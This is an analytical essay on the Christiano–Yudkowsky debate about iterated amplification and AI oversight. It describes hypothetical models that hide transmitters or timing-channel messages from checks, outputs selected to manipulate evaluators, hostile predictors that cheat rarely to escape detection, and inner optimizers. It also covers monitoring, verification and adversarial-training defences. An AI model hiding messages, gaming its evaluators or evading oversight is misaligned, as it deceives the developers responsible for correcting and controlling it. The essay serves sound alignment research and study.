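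Christiano didn't think Hessian-free optimization was among the harder cases. He saw a good chance that people with moderate training could learn to break such a task into tiny pieces without acting like transistors, and he expected good demonstrations within one to two years. A demonstration wouldn't have to include the whole tree. People could answer the sub-questions in the ordinary way, and a sceptic could challenge any answer and see it worked out in smaller pieces. Following one doubt from top to bottom of a six-level tree would mean examining only six of its 111,111 pieces. When a reader asked two years later whether the demonstrations had appeared, Christiano said he thought not, and that experiments on easier problems in physics had gone much more slowly than he had hoped.

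### AlphaGo and the network with only its own opinion

Christiano's working model for the loop was AlphaGo Zero. His October 2017 essay *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* describes the program as learning two functions. The first, p, predicts which move the program will eventually choose, and the second, v, estimates who will win. Both guide the 1,600 steps of tree search behind each move. In amplification, the assistant takes the place of p, and a group of assistants takes the place of the search.

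Christiano never proposed using tree search itself outside Go. He wrote that a tree search for some simple goal in the real world wouldn't preserve alignment. He hoped that "think longer" might, if the system started close enough to aligned that it in some sense wanted to be aligned.

Yudkowsky replied that AlphaGo stays on course because people understand tree search and know that its results can feed into more tree search, and because an exact rule outside the network determines who has won. He argued that amplification lacks this. For contrast, he imagined a recurrent neural network (one that feeds its internal state back into itself) whose Go moves get somewhat better the longer it runs. An overly optimistic designer trains a second network to jump straight to the state the first one reaches after 100 passes, lets the first network run for 200 more passes from there, trains on that result,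 and so on. The designer expects this to produce a network that keeps getting better at Go, because the original was trying to win.

Suppose, for example, that every 100 passes close half of the remaining gap between the network's current move and the move it would eventually settle on. Training on the result of 100 passes lets the next network start halfway there. Another 200 passes bring it seven-eighths of the way, and training on that result lets the following network start there. Each round of training lets the network reach the same final move in fewer passes, even if that move is a losing opening.

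The contrast with AlphaGo Zero is a little less sharp than Yudkowsky made it. When choosing a move, the program mostly doesn't play the game out to the end, so it relies on v, the network's own estimate. After a game ends, the rules of Go determine the result, and the program corrects v to match it. But this correction is enough to keep the program's learning tied to the real game. Charlie Steiner pointed out in a comment on Christiano's 2019 repost of the essay that someone wins even if both players move at random, and that the result stops p from drifting away from reality.

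Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is better grounded than amplification in general, and more likely to be stable. He said this was partly why he and his colleagues had run their toy experiments. Those experiments used a program in place of the person, so they couldn't show whether a person's judgment would ground the process well enough.

Amplification has its own anchor, since a person answers the small questions at the bottom of the tree without help. The disagreement then becomes whether a person who keeps thinking goes on improving or, like the recurrent network, settles on whatever opinion they started with.

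Christiano conceded that amplification can do no better than letting the person think for as long as they like. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he thought that even people with only a short time will eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions they face.

Yudkowsky took this to mean that amplification works only if the thing it amplifies could become very smart in the limit. He was willing to grant that about Christiano himself, and he believed that a civilization of long-lived Christianos could do nice things, though it might also go wrong. But each worker in the scheme gets only a day, because training needs many examples. A hundred people supplying a hundred examples each would need a little over three months at a day per example, and more than eight years at a month per example. Yudkowsky also understood that the first workers would be less clever than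 the average person. He wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 who lived for one day would ever invent fire or the wheel.

"Thinking for longer" can mean one person thinking for a year or 365 people thinking for a day each. The one person's understanding can grow from day to day, while the 365 can pass on only what they manage to write down. Christiano's claim about convergence is most plausible for the one person, but his scheme uses the 365. The history of science partly supports him, since people built up science over generations by leaving notes for one another, but each of them had decades to learn how to read the notes.

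Unlike the recurrent network, people can often test an answer by checking a proof or running a program, which can show them that an opinion is mistaken. On questions of that sort, the comparison with the network is unfair to Christiano. It is much fairer for economic policy and the other jobs he gave as reasons for wanting amplification, because he chose those jobs for having no ready test, and the group has little besides its own opinion to rely on.

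### Removing the bad pressures

Yudkowsky saw one way that simple workers might produce something clever without understanding it. Enough of them could together run a genetic algorithm, which generates many candidates, keeps the ones that score best, varies them and repeats. The score would be the workers' approval. Yudkowsky expected this process to find outputs that manipulate the workers into reporting high approval, since a person who lives for one day is not a secure system.

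Christiano agreed that aligned workers can carry out unaligned optimization, which leaves the designers with the problem they started with. In his main reply to the Chinese Room argument, he wrote, "Unalignment isn't a thing that magically happens; it's the result of specific optimization pressures". The aim was therefore to combine agents without adding any such pressures.

The clerks show what he meant. Suppose the firm hires one more clerk, who checks the total by adding up its digits. Since 2,916 is a multiple of 9, the correct total and the sum of its digits must be too. The digits of the correct total, 13,816,008, add up to 27, so it passes. The digits of 13,817,008, the total that was $10 too high, add up to 28, so it fails. This clerk would catch about eight random slips in nine without following the calculation. But suppose somebody tries out altered rulebooks until one gets past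 the check. If a line tells the fourth clerk to add 9 instead of 1, the total becomes 13,825,008. Its digits also add up to 27, so it passes even though it is $90 too high.

The clerks are equally ignorant in both cases, but the check fails in the second because someone selected the rulebook for its ability to pass. So Christiano is right that ignorance among the parts isn't dangerous by itself, and the Chinese Room argument gives no reason to expect a group to acquire harmful aims spontaneously. Yudkowsky's request for a positive assumption is still only partly met. "Add capability without adding problematic optimization" states the assumption he asked for as a goal, and Christiano had no method that was known to achieve it.

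The goal assumes that a group can become very capable without searching hard. Christiano acknowledged in the comments that people sometimes solve problems by a stroke of insight that nobody can break into steps. A group could replace the insight by generating a great many possible solutions and testing them all, but the danger grows with the number of candidates. Suppose one candidate in 100,000 happens to fool its evaluator into giving it top marks. A group that tests ten candidates has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of meeting one. A group that tests a million will meet about ten and is likely to choose one of them.

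Christiano's defence was that the group can put far more work into evaluating a proposed solution than went into finding it. The same applies to a theory that predicts well but that nobody can take apart. If the theory secretly contains a process that is trying to subvert the group, that process has to think about how to do it, and workers who can follow those thoughts piece by piece can catch it. He expected that examining a candidate would only ever require easier searches than the one that produced it, so the argument would not be circular. This defence replaces the claim that people can divide up all hard thinking with the weaker, more believable claim that they can divide up the judging of it. But it works only if the judges can withstand candidates that an intense search has selected for pleasing them.

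Another assumption is that the workers don't bring bad pressures with them. One commenter on *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* accused Christiano of wilful blindness for claiming to have removed the pressure towards misalignment, when even ordinary employers can't rely on employees to share their aims. Christiano replied that he aimed to remove it but hadn't claimed to have done so. He added that employees come with an evolutionary history of pressure towards pursuing their own ends.

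He then listed pressures that worried him in a group of people. Its members may deliberately optimize to stay competitive, in ways they can't keep aligned. Ideas may spread because they are good at spreading. A person may sometimes begin to plan for harmful ends, at random or because of an unusual situation. He said he was struggling with all of these and believed there were plausible ways of dealing with them. Another commenter raised the possibility of corruption. The assistants in each round can use the previous round's assistants, and if they care even slightly about their own happiness, they may start trading favours.

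Dividing up work can push a group toward a goal the operator doesn't want, even when no worker is malicious. In Zhu's YouTube example, the request for more views came without an explanation, and it set a target that differed from what the operator wanted. To avoid this, whoever divides a problem has to pass down the reason for each piece with it, which is hard to do in a dozen letters.

A more sceptical commenter concluded that safety depends on the plan for combining the workers' small pieces of work, and that the workers' own alignment hardly matters so long as they do their jobs faithfully. Getting that plan right looked to the commenter just as hard as the original alignment problem. In Christiano's scheme, the workers write the plan as they go, in questions that other workers can read, which helps as long as the readers understand the questions. Once the tasks are so small that the workers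 act like transistors, they understand the plan no better than the clerks understand the rulebook.

Companies are the nearest real example of a group that can do what none of its members can. A commenter named Eli argued that ordinary bureaucracies do behave badly, but only moderately. Their staff don't seem to be running a program that nobody understands. Executives have a fair but coarse idea of the whole and rely on middle managers to notice trouble in particular teams. A small team can't do much damage alone. This supports Christiano to the extent that a hierarchy can pass understanding upwards in summaries, so that nobody needs to know everything. But courts, customers and rivals also restrain a company from outside, and its employees have years to learn what it does, while Christiano's workers have a day.

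## Spring 2018: Is copying a person harder than outdoing one?

In iterated amplification, trained models take the place of the human clerks and one-day workers. In the second half of *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky considered whether anyone could train such models safely. He thought a model that copied a person exactly would avoid a problem that affects most other ways of training, but would be harder to build than a machine that surpasses the person.

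### X and only X

A developer who wants a program that solves a Rubik's Cube can easily check one by running it on thousands of scrambled cubes and counting the moves. The developer can turn that check into a score and train a model to write programs that score well. Yudkowsky imagined that one of these programs solves every cube and, while it runs, also switches the computer's memory in a pattern that gives off mobile-phone signals. It would get full marks because the check only measures how well it solves cubes.

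Yudkowsky called this the X-and-only-X problem. X is whatever the developer can easily check, here solving the cube. The developer wants a program that the model has optimized only for X, with no hidden purpose Y. A developer who thinks of phone signals can test for them, but another program might leak a message through tiny delays between its moves. No simple score covers every Y a clever model could come up with.

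He expected this to slow careful developers down. A team that doesn't mind the risk can build the X check and start training, while a careful team has to solve new basic problems first. He didn't think the problems were unsolvable, but he thought that they and similar difficulties would very plausibly add two years to a project.

Christiano described the cause a little differently. He wrote that training optimizes the model only for X but is liable to produce an inner optimizer aiming at Y, and the model's actions then serve both X and Y. On this description, Y comes from the model's own aims, so a developer who could examine those aims could look for Y there as well as in the finished program.

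One commenter suggested replacing the pass-or-fail check with a model that predicts how much people would value any outcome, so that a hidden transmitter would lower the program's score. This works only if the predicting model notices the transmitter. Another commenter thought X could be broad enough that little outside it would matter, for example "be a competent assistant that avoids catastrophes and accepts correction". The commenter admitted that most of the difficulty then lies in training a model that has this property and not something close to it.

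Exact imitation would make these repairs unnecessary. Like Christiano's copycat, an exact copy does only what the person would do, so nobody has to list the things it mustn't do. A model trained to win the person's approval, by contrast, may do so by deceiving them. Yudkowsky called exact imitation the most interesting idea in Christiano's proposal and said it was why he stayed excited about Christiano's thinking. He called Christiano and the researcher Carl Shulman reasonably aligned, and said he would be fairly comfortable with somebody giving them the keys to the universe because he expected them to hand the keys back.

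Another commenter warned that if a community gives power to people with good values, everyone else has a reason to fake good values. If the community judges values by blog posts, people will learn to write the right blog posts. This is a fair worry about whom to copy, but it doesn't affect the technical point that an exact copy is as trustworthy as the original.

### Shusaku and the pocket calculator

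Yudkowsky thought it obvious that imitating a person exactly is harder for a machine than outperforming them. His example was Shusaku, a nineteenth-century Japanese master of Go. A program can beat Shusaku with any moves that are better than his. To convince a scholar that it is Shusaku, it has to find the moves he would have chosen, including the weak ones. A reader of the exchange explained that there are many ways to be as skilled as someone, but few, perhaps only one, to be indistinguishable from them.

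His other example was a pocket calculator. People are much smarter than calculators, but they can't imitate one without pencil and paper. A calculator multiplies 4,738 by 2,916 at once, which hardly anybody can do in their head. The imitator needs all the calculator's abilities as well as its own. Similarly, a machine that passes for a person has to know which sums people get wrong and how long they take to do them.

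In a strict Turing test, a judge questions a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart. Yudkowsky thought that a machine that passed would probably be smarter than anyone on Earth, because it would need its own abilities plus every human ability that could show up during the test. An exact imitator would also have to avoid errors that no judge could detect. He repeated his 2017 argument that learning to imitate a person exactly requires hypotheses the size of a human mind, and he had no doubt that a system able to handle them would be a superintelligence.

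This creates two problems for amplification. Developers could build dangerous AI some time before they could build an exact imitator, and somebody might cause harm in the meantime. The circularity he had pointed out in 2017 would also return, since the first step would already require an unaligned superintelligence. Later rounds would need even more capability because the model would have to imitate whole groups of people.

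Yudkowsky considered two ways to use such a system safely. The developers could isolate it so completely that it learned only from examples of human behaviour and never asked questions of its own. Or they could already have a method of safely directing it to imitate humans. But a method that safely directs a superintelligence already solves much of the alignment problem, and amplification would then depend on it.

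A developer could avoid all this by accepting a cruder copy made by a weaker model, but Yudkowsky expected that the copy would have to be very crude before it was easy to make. By then, it might no longer be a copy of something very intelligent, human, or known to be aligned. He thought that even copying people with an IQ of 90 who think for one day would take a model capable of powerful engineering and of deceiving its developers, if the copies had to be generally intelligent and stay well-meaning inside an enormous bureaucracy.

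One commenter objected to the word "superintelligence". The commenter argued that existing systems search for hypotheses that fit the data, and that some beat people at predicting stock prices without trying to break out of anything. The commenter saw no reason to expect a sudden change as such systems improve. The comparison with stock prices is weaker than it looks, though, because predicting people probably requires planning, as Christiano had mostly granted before 2018.

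The examples of Shusaku and the calculator show that exact copying is harder than outdoing the original, but not how exact the copy needs to be. A person with pencil and paper would never pass for a calculator but still gets the right total, and language models were later useful long before their imitation of people was exact. The dilemma therefore depends on Yudkowsky's further claim that an inexact copy loses the safety of an exact one.

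### Three kinds of inexactness

Yudkowsky argued that the answer depends on what kind of error the copy makes, and he compared three kinds. In one, the copy's outputs are always a short straight-line distance from the person's when both are written as lists of numbers. He expected the guarantee to disappear quickly in that case if a clever adversary chose the differences. A 10,000-character program could match the person's in 9,900 characters and hold the code for the phone signals in the other 100.

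Another possibility is a copy that behaves exactly like Christiano but is five IQ points less intelligent. Yudkowsky thought that if the developers knew this was the only difference, they would have a pretty good guarantee. Such a copy would write slower programs for solving the cube, but would be no more likely to hide a transmitter in them.

Lastly, the copy might be good enough that people can't tell it from a person. In that case, Yudkowsky thought, the developers would have no guarantee against any Y that people can't detect, and there are very many. For the same reason, he didn't believe people could make an untrusted superintelligence safe by reading its outputs and throwing away the ones that look bad.

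Of these copies, only the duller Christiano might be easy to tell from the original, because it makes ordinary mistakes, but it is also the safest. A copy's safety therefore depends less on how closely it resembles the original than on whether its errors serve some purpose of its own.

Christiano answered that the models don't have to be accurate, because his argument for amplification rests on avoiding harmful optimization. Imperfect imitations could make many mistakes as long as they pursued nothing harmful. They might be too incompetent to be useful, which he counted as another problem for amplification to handle, but "being a lot dumber" would not make them unaligned. One commenter similarly distinguished a malign plan disguised as a benign one from an imperfection that goes unnoticed, and saw a good case for worrying only about the disguised plan.

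A different commenter had argued with Christiano about whether people could serve as assistants to aliens. The commenter doubted it at first, because human and alien brains and cultures would differ so much that the assistants might need to learn endless details to avoid disaster. The commenter later found it more plausible, because there aren't many ways to cause a catastrophe that threatens a whole species, and an outsider can recognize most of them in advance. If so, a copy can misunderstand a lot about people and still be safe, as long as it is trying to help.

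But the developers still have to know that the copy's errors are of this harmless kind, and training only measures how well the copy predicts. A copy that cheats once in a million messages predicts almost as well as one that never cheats.

### One honest predictor in a million

Yudkowsky returned to the idea of a million competing predictors, which he said Christiano had once described to him as a way to deal with this. If the predictors differ enough, at least one will happen to have faithful prediction as its only goal. Wherever the predictors disagree, the developers test them against real people and discard those that turn out to be wrong. Yudkowsky pointed out that this takes a million times as much computation, and then tried to work out how many human samples it would take.

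Imagine a group whose members exchange a quadrillion (10¹⁵) messages in answering a question, and suppose that a hostile predictor could corrupt the answer by replacing a billion (10⁹) of them. It has to replace only one message in a million, so it gives fake messages a share ε = 10⁹/10¹⁵ = 10⁻⁶ of its probability and takes that share evenly from the genuine ones. Whenever a real person sends a message to which the honest predictor gave probability p, the hostile predictor gave it only (1 − ε)p. After n messages from real people, the odds on the hostile predictor against the honest one have fallen by a factor of

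(1 − ε)ⁿ ≈ e^(−εn)

With n equal to a million, the factor is 1/e, or about 0.37. To reach odds of 1000 to 1, the developers need n = ln(1000)/ε, or about 6.9 million messages, which Yudkowsky rounded to seven million. Each message takes someone a day of thought.

Luck makes this worse, because the hostile predictors can also bet on random choices, such as which of two equally good words a person will use. Suppose each predicts ten such choices with certainty. One that gets all ten right gains a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 over an honest predictor that gave each choice 50%. If a million predictors make different predictions, about a thousand will get all ten right and so start 1000 to 1 ahead. Cancelling that lead takes another 7 million messages, which gives Yudkowsky's total of 14 million.

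That total is somewhat low for the million rivals taken together. If every predictor starts out equally likely to be the honest one, the rivals' combined odds relative to the honest predictor average a million times e^(−εn) after n messages. At 14 million messages that is still about 0.8, so the honest predictor is roughly as likely as all its rivals combined. Reaching odds of 1000 to 1 in its favor takes ln(10⁹)/ε messages, or nearly 21 million.

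A hundred trusted people each supplying one message a day would need 383 years to reach 14 million, and a million people would need two weeks. Yudkowsky suspected that the requirement might be 14 million for each hostile predictor. He didn't explain why, but a hostile predictor can behave perfectly until a moment it chooses. If a million of them took turns, messages collected during one's turn would give no evidence about the next, and collecting enough would take trillions of days of work.

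Christiano's best guess was that, under plausible assumptions, the task needs only O(1) samples per bad predictor, a number that stays below some fixed limit. He called the mathematics tricky but not very scary compared with the other problems they faced.

He didn't give an argument for the estimate, so this reconstruction may not match his reasoning. The samples in Yudkowsky's calculation carry little information because they come from ordinary moments, when honest and hostile predictors make nearly the same predictions. The developers can compare the predictors without asking anybody and save their questions for moments of strong disagreement. Suppose an honest predictor gives a person one chance in 1,000 of approving a request, while a hostile one gives nine in ten. The developers ask the person, who almost certainly refuses. The refusal cuts the hostile predictor's odds about tenfold,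 and after three such refusals they are 1,000 to 1 against.

The KWIK ("knows what it knows") framework offered some precedent for this kind of saving. Taylor and colleagues had cited it as an example of the strong guarantees they wanted. A KWIK learner must either answer correctly or admit ignorance and ask. In the simplest case, where every question has one fixed answer, each answer to a question on which the remaining predictors disagree eliminates at least one of them, so a learner starting with a million predictors asks at most 999,999 questions.

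A hostile predictor can avoid strong disagreements by giving every planted message a chance of only one in a million, which a small number of samples can't distinguish from zero. But the developers could refuse to send any message that one of the surviving predictors rates as far too unlikely, so the honest predictor would block the planted ones. A hostile predictor could abuse this rule by objecting to ordinary messages. But if it rated one ordinary message in a hundred as nearly impossible, it would be exposed after about a hundred samples, when a real person sent such a message.

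The reconstruction has two weaknesses. First, the predictors' disagreements influence which questions people see, whereas Yudkowsky wanted to keep an untrusted superintelligence from choosing any questions at all. Second, at least one predictor must be almost exactly right. If every predictor is a rough copy, they will disagree all the time, and the developers can't easily tell a hostile predictor from an inaccurate one.

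Yudkowsky considered that the larger problem and said his own scheme would also fail on imperfect imitations. Christiano thought they could probably solve it. In his experience, mathematical problems of this kind were either impossible or far easier than most of alignment.

Yudkowsky also doubted that the predictors could be compared, because there are too many possible text messages for any predictor to write out a probability for each. This is less of an obstacle than he feared, since scoring a predictor on a message already sent requires only its probability for that message. A predictor that writes word by word can calculate this by multiplying together its probabilities for the successive words.

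He also considered having another model try to tell the copies from real people, as Arbital's guide to training imitators had proposed. He thought this judge would have to be at least as smart as the copier and the developers would have to trust it, which leads back to the original difficulty. A few minutes later he added that he might see a way to do it with fewer samples, but he didn't describe it.

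Christiano was no longer defending the scheme with a million predictors. He said he had mentioned it as one of three possible approaches when Yudkowsky asked how anyone could solve the problem. He agreed that a millionfold slowdown would be fatal, and knew of techniques that might reduce it, such as representing the collection implicitly within a smaller system. But he had since become pessimistic about those too, partly because he thought even a million predictors wouldn't be enough.

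### Informed oversight

Christiano agreed with most of Yudkowsky's case against exact imitation. He wrote that a perfect copy would avoid the X-and-only-X problem, but he didn't think one was plausible, and his approach had never relied on one. He proposed solving the problem in two steps. A smarter overseer would work out whether an action had been optimized for some harmful Y, and other methods would look for situations in which the model might suddenly behave badly. He said that if Yudkowsky convinced him either step was impossible, he would be largely convinced he was doomed.

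He called the first step informed oversight, a name that predates the exchange. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes a strong agent B that rewards a weaker agent A for producing an output y. The reward, B(y), is B's estimate of the output's true value, U(y). If B(y) is an efficient estimate relative to A, meaning that A can't predict B's errors, then A does best by producing outputs that really are valuable. But B can be smarter than A and still make errors that A can predict, because only A knows how it produced y.

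Christiano had used plagiarism in art to illustrate this. An agent that has seen ten million pictures can easily copy an obscure one. An overseer with better judgment may admire the result, and might have to search all ten million pictures to find out that it is a copy. The overseer needs to know about the original, as the agent does, and general intelligence doesn't supply that knowledge.

To be safe, an overseer might reward only actions whose benefits it can see for itself. In a later discussion, Christiano explained that this would give the agent no reason to use knowledge the overseer lacks. Less cautious developers, who rewarded results, would get more out of their systems. So the overseer has to know whatever the agent knows that bears on the decision. Christiano later tried to define this requirement precisely as "ascription universality", the property of a question-answering system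 that is better informed than any particular simpler computation.

In 2018 he suggested letting the overseer inspect the weaker agent's thinking, for example by sharing weights (the numbers a network learns in training) between the agent and a second model that generates explanations. If the agent has learned that a certain pattern of memory use sends phone signals, the explaining model would have the same knowledge, and the overseer could ask it what the pattern is for.

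This would make Yudkowsky's transmitter much easier to find. But whoever trains the explaining model must be able to tell a true explanation from one that only sounds true, which is the X-and-only-X problem again. Christiano relied on each round's overseer being smarter than the agent, so the safety of informed oversight depends on amplification having worked in every earlier round.

MIRI researchers had been working on both halves of this argument. Taylor and colleagues' 2016 agenda has separate topics for imitating people who are doing difficult tasks and for training a system to help its overseer judge it accurately. So the institute did not dispute Christiano's view that these problems were worth solving. Christiano later continued this line of work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which lists among the possible ingredients of its research a tool for telling whether a model's outputs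 look good "for the right reasons".

### Guarding against the worst case

Informed oversight covers only the actions an overseer examines. A model could behave well on all of them and still do something terrible in a situation that never came up in training. Christiano had discussed this danger a few weeks before Yudkowsky wrote. He was mainly interested in malign failures, in which the model uses its intelligence to do harm, rather than ordinary mistakes. He considered three approaches, each more likely to work if the overseer was much smarter than the model.

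One was adversarial training, in which a second system searches for inputs that make the model misbehave, and the developers train the model on whatever it finds. Christiano recognized that no amount of searching would find every failure. He imagined that finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. One searcher would then reach the 24th in a year, and a thousand searchers dividing the work perfectly would reach only the 34th. Real situations are much more varied than any test, so the model would eventually encounter the 35th.

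Another approach was verification, which aims to prove that no input makes the model behave badly. This requires a specification of bad behaviour, which nobody can write down for a general assistant. Christiano hoped to use a slow, trusted model of the overseer as the specification, and to build trusted models for later rounds by amplification. He had no satisfactory way to get the first trusted model, but thought developers could begin with a narrow range of questions or a weak system.

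The third was transparency, or examining the model's internal reasoning. Christiano imagined aliens who breed people to solve mathematical problems. The aliens see only that their mathematicians always do the work. If the aliens could see into the mathematicians' heads, they might discover that the mathematicians work because they expect to die otherwise, and would stop as soon as they could escape.

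He argued that malign failures should be easier to find this way than ordinary ones, because training makes a model intelligent only by improving what it does on the training examples. Any part of the model clever enough to do harm must therefore have been active on those examples, even if it was doing something harmless, and the developers can look for it there. He also warned developers against correcting each bad thought they found and carrying on, because after many rounds they might have removed only the bad thoughts they could understand.

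Rohin Shah summarized the exchange in his *Alignment Newsletter*. He was somewhat optimistic about informed oversight if people had strong tools for interpreting models, but much less so if they had to rely on methods such as verification, which he thought unlikely to scale far. In a separate comment, he pointed out that an adversary has to find every way a model could fail, because any one of them could cause a catastrophe. The techniques therefore offered extra protection in 2018, but no guarantee.

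Evan Hubinger later developed the adversarial approach at OpenAI, with Christiano's guidance, in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. He took from Christiano the idea of a standard for "acceptable" behaviour. A model that always meets the standard and does well on average must satisfy its developers, and requiring the standard must not make training much harder. In the relaxed version, the adversary can describe a kind of input without producing an example. For instance, it can't forge a bank's digital signature, but it can specify a message with a valid one to test how the model would respond.

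Daniel Ziegler, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues tried ordinary adversarial training on a language task in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022). They trained a classifier to block any story continuation in which somebody got hurt, and gave people a tool to help them find injuries it missed. Training on these failures roughly doubled the time people needed to find another. Fixing a single failure would have the same effect if failures were spaced as in Christiano's illustration. One reader had hoped the time would grow by many orders of magnitude.

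In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler credited Christiano with dividing alignment into the difficulty of judging a system's actions and the danger of rare catastrophic failures. These two problems correspond to the two steps of Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky. The classifier experiment dealt only with rare failures, and judging was easy because people can tell whether somebody in a story gets hurt.

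### Yudkowsky's conditions

Yudkowsky ended his critique with a list of what he would have to believe before he took a practical interest in the scheme. He wrote D for the degree of imperfection that a version of amplification can tolerate, and called a copy with that much imperfection a D-imitation. A DD-imitation is a D-imitation of a group that is itself made of D-imitations. If A[1] is a D-imitation of the person, A[2] is a DD-imitation. He asked for four things:

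1. Developers can build AI capable of learning D-imitations and DD-imitations before someone else's unaligned AI ends the world.
2. Both kinds of copy reliably keep the goodness of the people they imitate, in spite of their errors.
3. Groups of copies become capable enough to perform a "pivotal act", Yudkowsky's term for a step large enough to remove the danger from other AI projects, and the copies' good intentions govern what the group does. This still holds for DD-imitations.
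4. Developers can either trust one powerful AI to produce the copies faithfully or extract faithful copies from many AIs that they mostly can't trust.

He objected to the first half of the fourth condition. If developers could trust an AI that powerful to imitate a person, he didn't see why they couldn't use the same method to align a powerful AI directly.

For the other half, he limited what the method could require. It couldn't depend on impossibly large tables of probabilities or on a trusted judge, unless someone showed where the judge came from. It had to work with very few samples, since he thought that clearing even 100 people as trustworthy enough to copy was "a huge damned ask". Otherwise, Christiano would have to show how to organize millions of mostly untrusted people into a group that everyone could trust with the task. And it should slow computing by a factor of something like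 20, not a million. A task that took a rival one day would then take 20 days, rather than more than 2,700 years.

Christiano considered the disagreement almost entirely technical. He thought that needing a million people wouldn't rule the scheme out, because of the work they would have to do, which he didn't describe. He was stricter than Yudkowsky about computing, and thought a scheme with even a tenfold slowdown was almost totally doomed, presumably because developers who accepted the slowdown would lose to those who didn't.

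Yudkowsky expected any attempt to end in one of three ways. Developers who insisted on the full computing power and number of samples would never get started, those who used weak AI to imitate people would fail, and those who used a superintelligence would die. The second prediction depends most on how much inexactness amplification can tolerate. Christiano thought it could tolerate a great deal if informed oversight and protection against the worst case both worked, and in 2018 he regarded both as hard, unsolved problems. Yudkowsky nonetheless recommended giving Christiano as much money as he said he could use.

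## Summer 2018: Does the scheme assume what it is meant to deliver?

One of Yudkowsky's objections applies even to versions of amplification that don't rely on exact imitation. He argued that if developers need an aligned and very capable AI before the loop can do anything useful, the loop only moves the alignment problem to its first round. Christiano and MIRI's researchers had already debated a version of this objection in an early exchange about AI systems that redesign themselves. Critics have since raised it against plans to have AI systems do alignment research.

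### The seed agent

MIRI was studying how an agent could rewrite its own code and still pursue the same goal. Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* traces the difficulty to logic, since an agent can't formally trust that whatever it believes is true. Christiano thought an AI that already did what people wanted could handle most of this problem itself. If such an AI understood why it was so capable, he thought, it would probably also understand why it was motivated to do the right things, especially with people there to explain.

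Fallenstein found this partly persuasive and, in *Trustworthy automated philosophy?*, sketched a plan based on it. It starts with a "seed agent" that shares its makers' values, reasons about computers and the world as well as they do, and has a clean design that they understand. The agent improves itself ten or twenty times, becoming about 30% more efficient each time. These gains compound to about 14-fold after ten rounds and 190-fold after twenty, making it many times more capable. At each step, the old version keeps running and watches the new one closely enough to notice a mistake or a thought about deceiving its predecessor. It can then shut the new version down and repair it.

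This plan is close to amplification, with an older version of the agent as the overseer. Fallenstein accepted that it had a good chance of working if the seed agent was as described, but doubted that anyone could build such an agent in time and know that they had done so. Its makers would need good reason to believe that it pursued the goals they gave it and that its reasoning would stay reliable on problems unlike any they had tested.

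According to Fallenstein, Yudkowsky worried mostly about the agent's goals. He initially thought that an agent able to prove fifty interesting theorems to the satisfaction of leading mathematicians would keep its goals through any later growth, whether or not people wanted those goals. Fallenstein worried more about the agent's reasoning, since proving theorems doesn't use every kind of thinking it would need, and nobody can trigger a hundred runaway self-improvements to see how often they go well. A commenter under the post, apparently Christiano, agreed with Yudkowsky that the goals were the greater difficulty but doubted that research on self-modification would help with them.

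### Reduction or relocation

In spring 2018 Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. His announcement, *Prize for probable problems*, listed the ways he thought it might fail. One was that a closer look at what amplification has to do might show that it "isn't getting around the fundamental problems that MIRI is interested in".

Eric Langlois argued in the comments that amplification might be a detour. Every assistant in the series has to preserve whatever matters about the person, H, whether H's values or corrigibility. Langlois wrote that if developers can show that distillation preserves it, they could probably use a similar method to distill it directly from H and train a powerful agent on the result. Christiano agreed that if anyone could train an aligned agent without starting from a more powerful aligned one, they could skip amplification, but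 his proposal was for the case where they can't. The amplified group is stronger than the model in training, so it can supervise the model in ways that H alone could not.

Yudkowsky made the same charge more forcefully in July 2018, in a long comment on *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, Alex Zhu's account of the scheme. He wrote that if people know how to do something, they can do it directly. He argued that nobody gets an airplane by learning to build birds, combining them into a platform that carries more weight than one bird can, and combining those platforms into larger ones, since the builders either understand aerodynamics or they don't. He also thought it wasn't obvious that a country would get honest government if voters chose representatives slightly smarter than themselves, who chose others slightly smarter again, and so on to the top.

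He applied this to the first useful assistant, which has to be clever enough to help make aligned successors better than gradient descent could. He thought a person with an IQ of 100 wouldn't build an aligned person with an IQ of 140, even with a thousand years to do it. So the first assistant must already be very smart and dangerous, and gradient descent alone would have to align it.

The FAQ also contains an argument for the opposite conclusion. Zhu supposes that someone with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's Last Theorem in 2,000 years. If someone with an IQ of 160 needs 100 years for each of those years, and the ratio is the same at 140 and 120, a person with an IQ of 120 could prove the theorem in 2,000 × 100³ years, or two billion. But a proof can be checked line by line, which lets each generation build on the lines that passed, and there is no comparable way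 to check whether a mind wants the right things.

Yudkowsky's example also requires more of the first assistant than the scheme does. Christiano replied that he was nearly always talking about cases where gradient descent does the optimizing. In those cases, the assistant helps to judge the next model but doesn't need to be able to design it.

Some chains of this kind do work. Fallenstein had mentioned Milawa, a program that checks mathematical proofs. It starts with a small verifier, which a user can replace with a more powerful one by giving the current verifier a proof that the replacement accepts only theorems the current one could also have established. To trust the powerful verifier, a person has to inspect only the small one and the mechanism that swaps them. This makes the task easier, because a short program is easier to read than a long one.

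Milawa works because its designers can state exactly what they want each verifier to preserve. Christiano had no equally exact statement of alignment for one assistant to prove about the next, so his overseers have to use judgment. Whether amplification makes the problem easier or only moves it elsewhere depends on how hard it is to judge a slightly weaker mind. The airplane comparison fails if judging one is much easier than building a trustworthy one, but Yudkowsky is right if judging requires the same understanding as building.

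Christiano also suggested a way to tell the difference over time. He compared his aim to writing a cryptography library that works for keys of any length. The programmers struggle to get it working and have to fix more problems the first few times they lengthen the keys. After that, they can run the same code with longer keys as computers get faster. A method that needs new insights at every increase in AI capability would not have solved the hard part. He thought there was more than a one-in-three chance that alignment scales well, and believed Yudkowsky was more than 90% sure that it doesn't.

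### Squiggles

Much of Yudkowsky's doubt about the first assistant came from how networks learn. He wrote that developers who train for a result get something that mostly produces the result "but has a bunch of weird squiggles". His example was the adversarial picture, which looks ordinary to people but makes an image classifier give an absurd label. He thought no realistic increase in computing power would remove the squiggles, and that they might grow into inner optimizers. An AI with squiggles would also be bad at training the next one, because the squiggles would affect what it learned from the examples.

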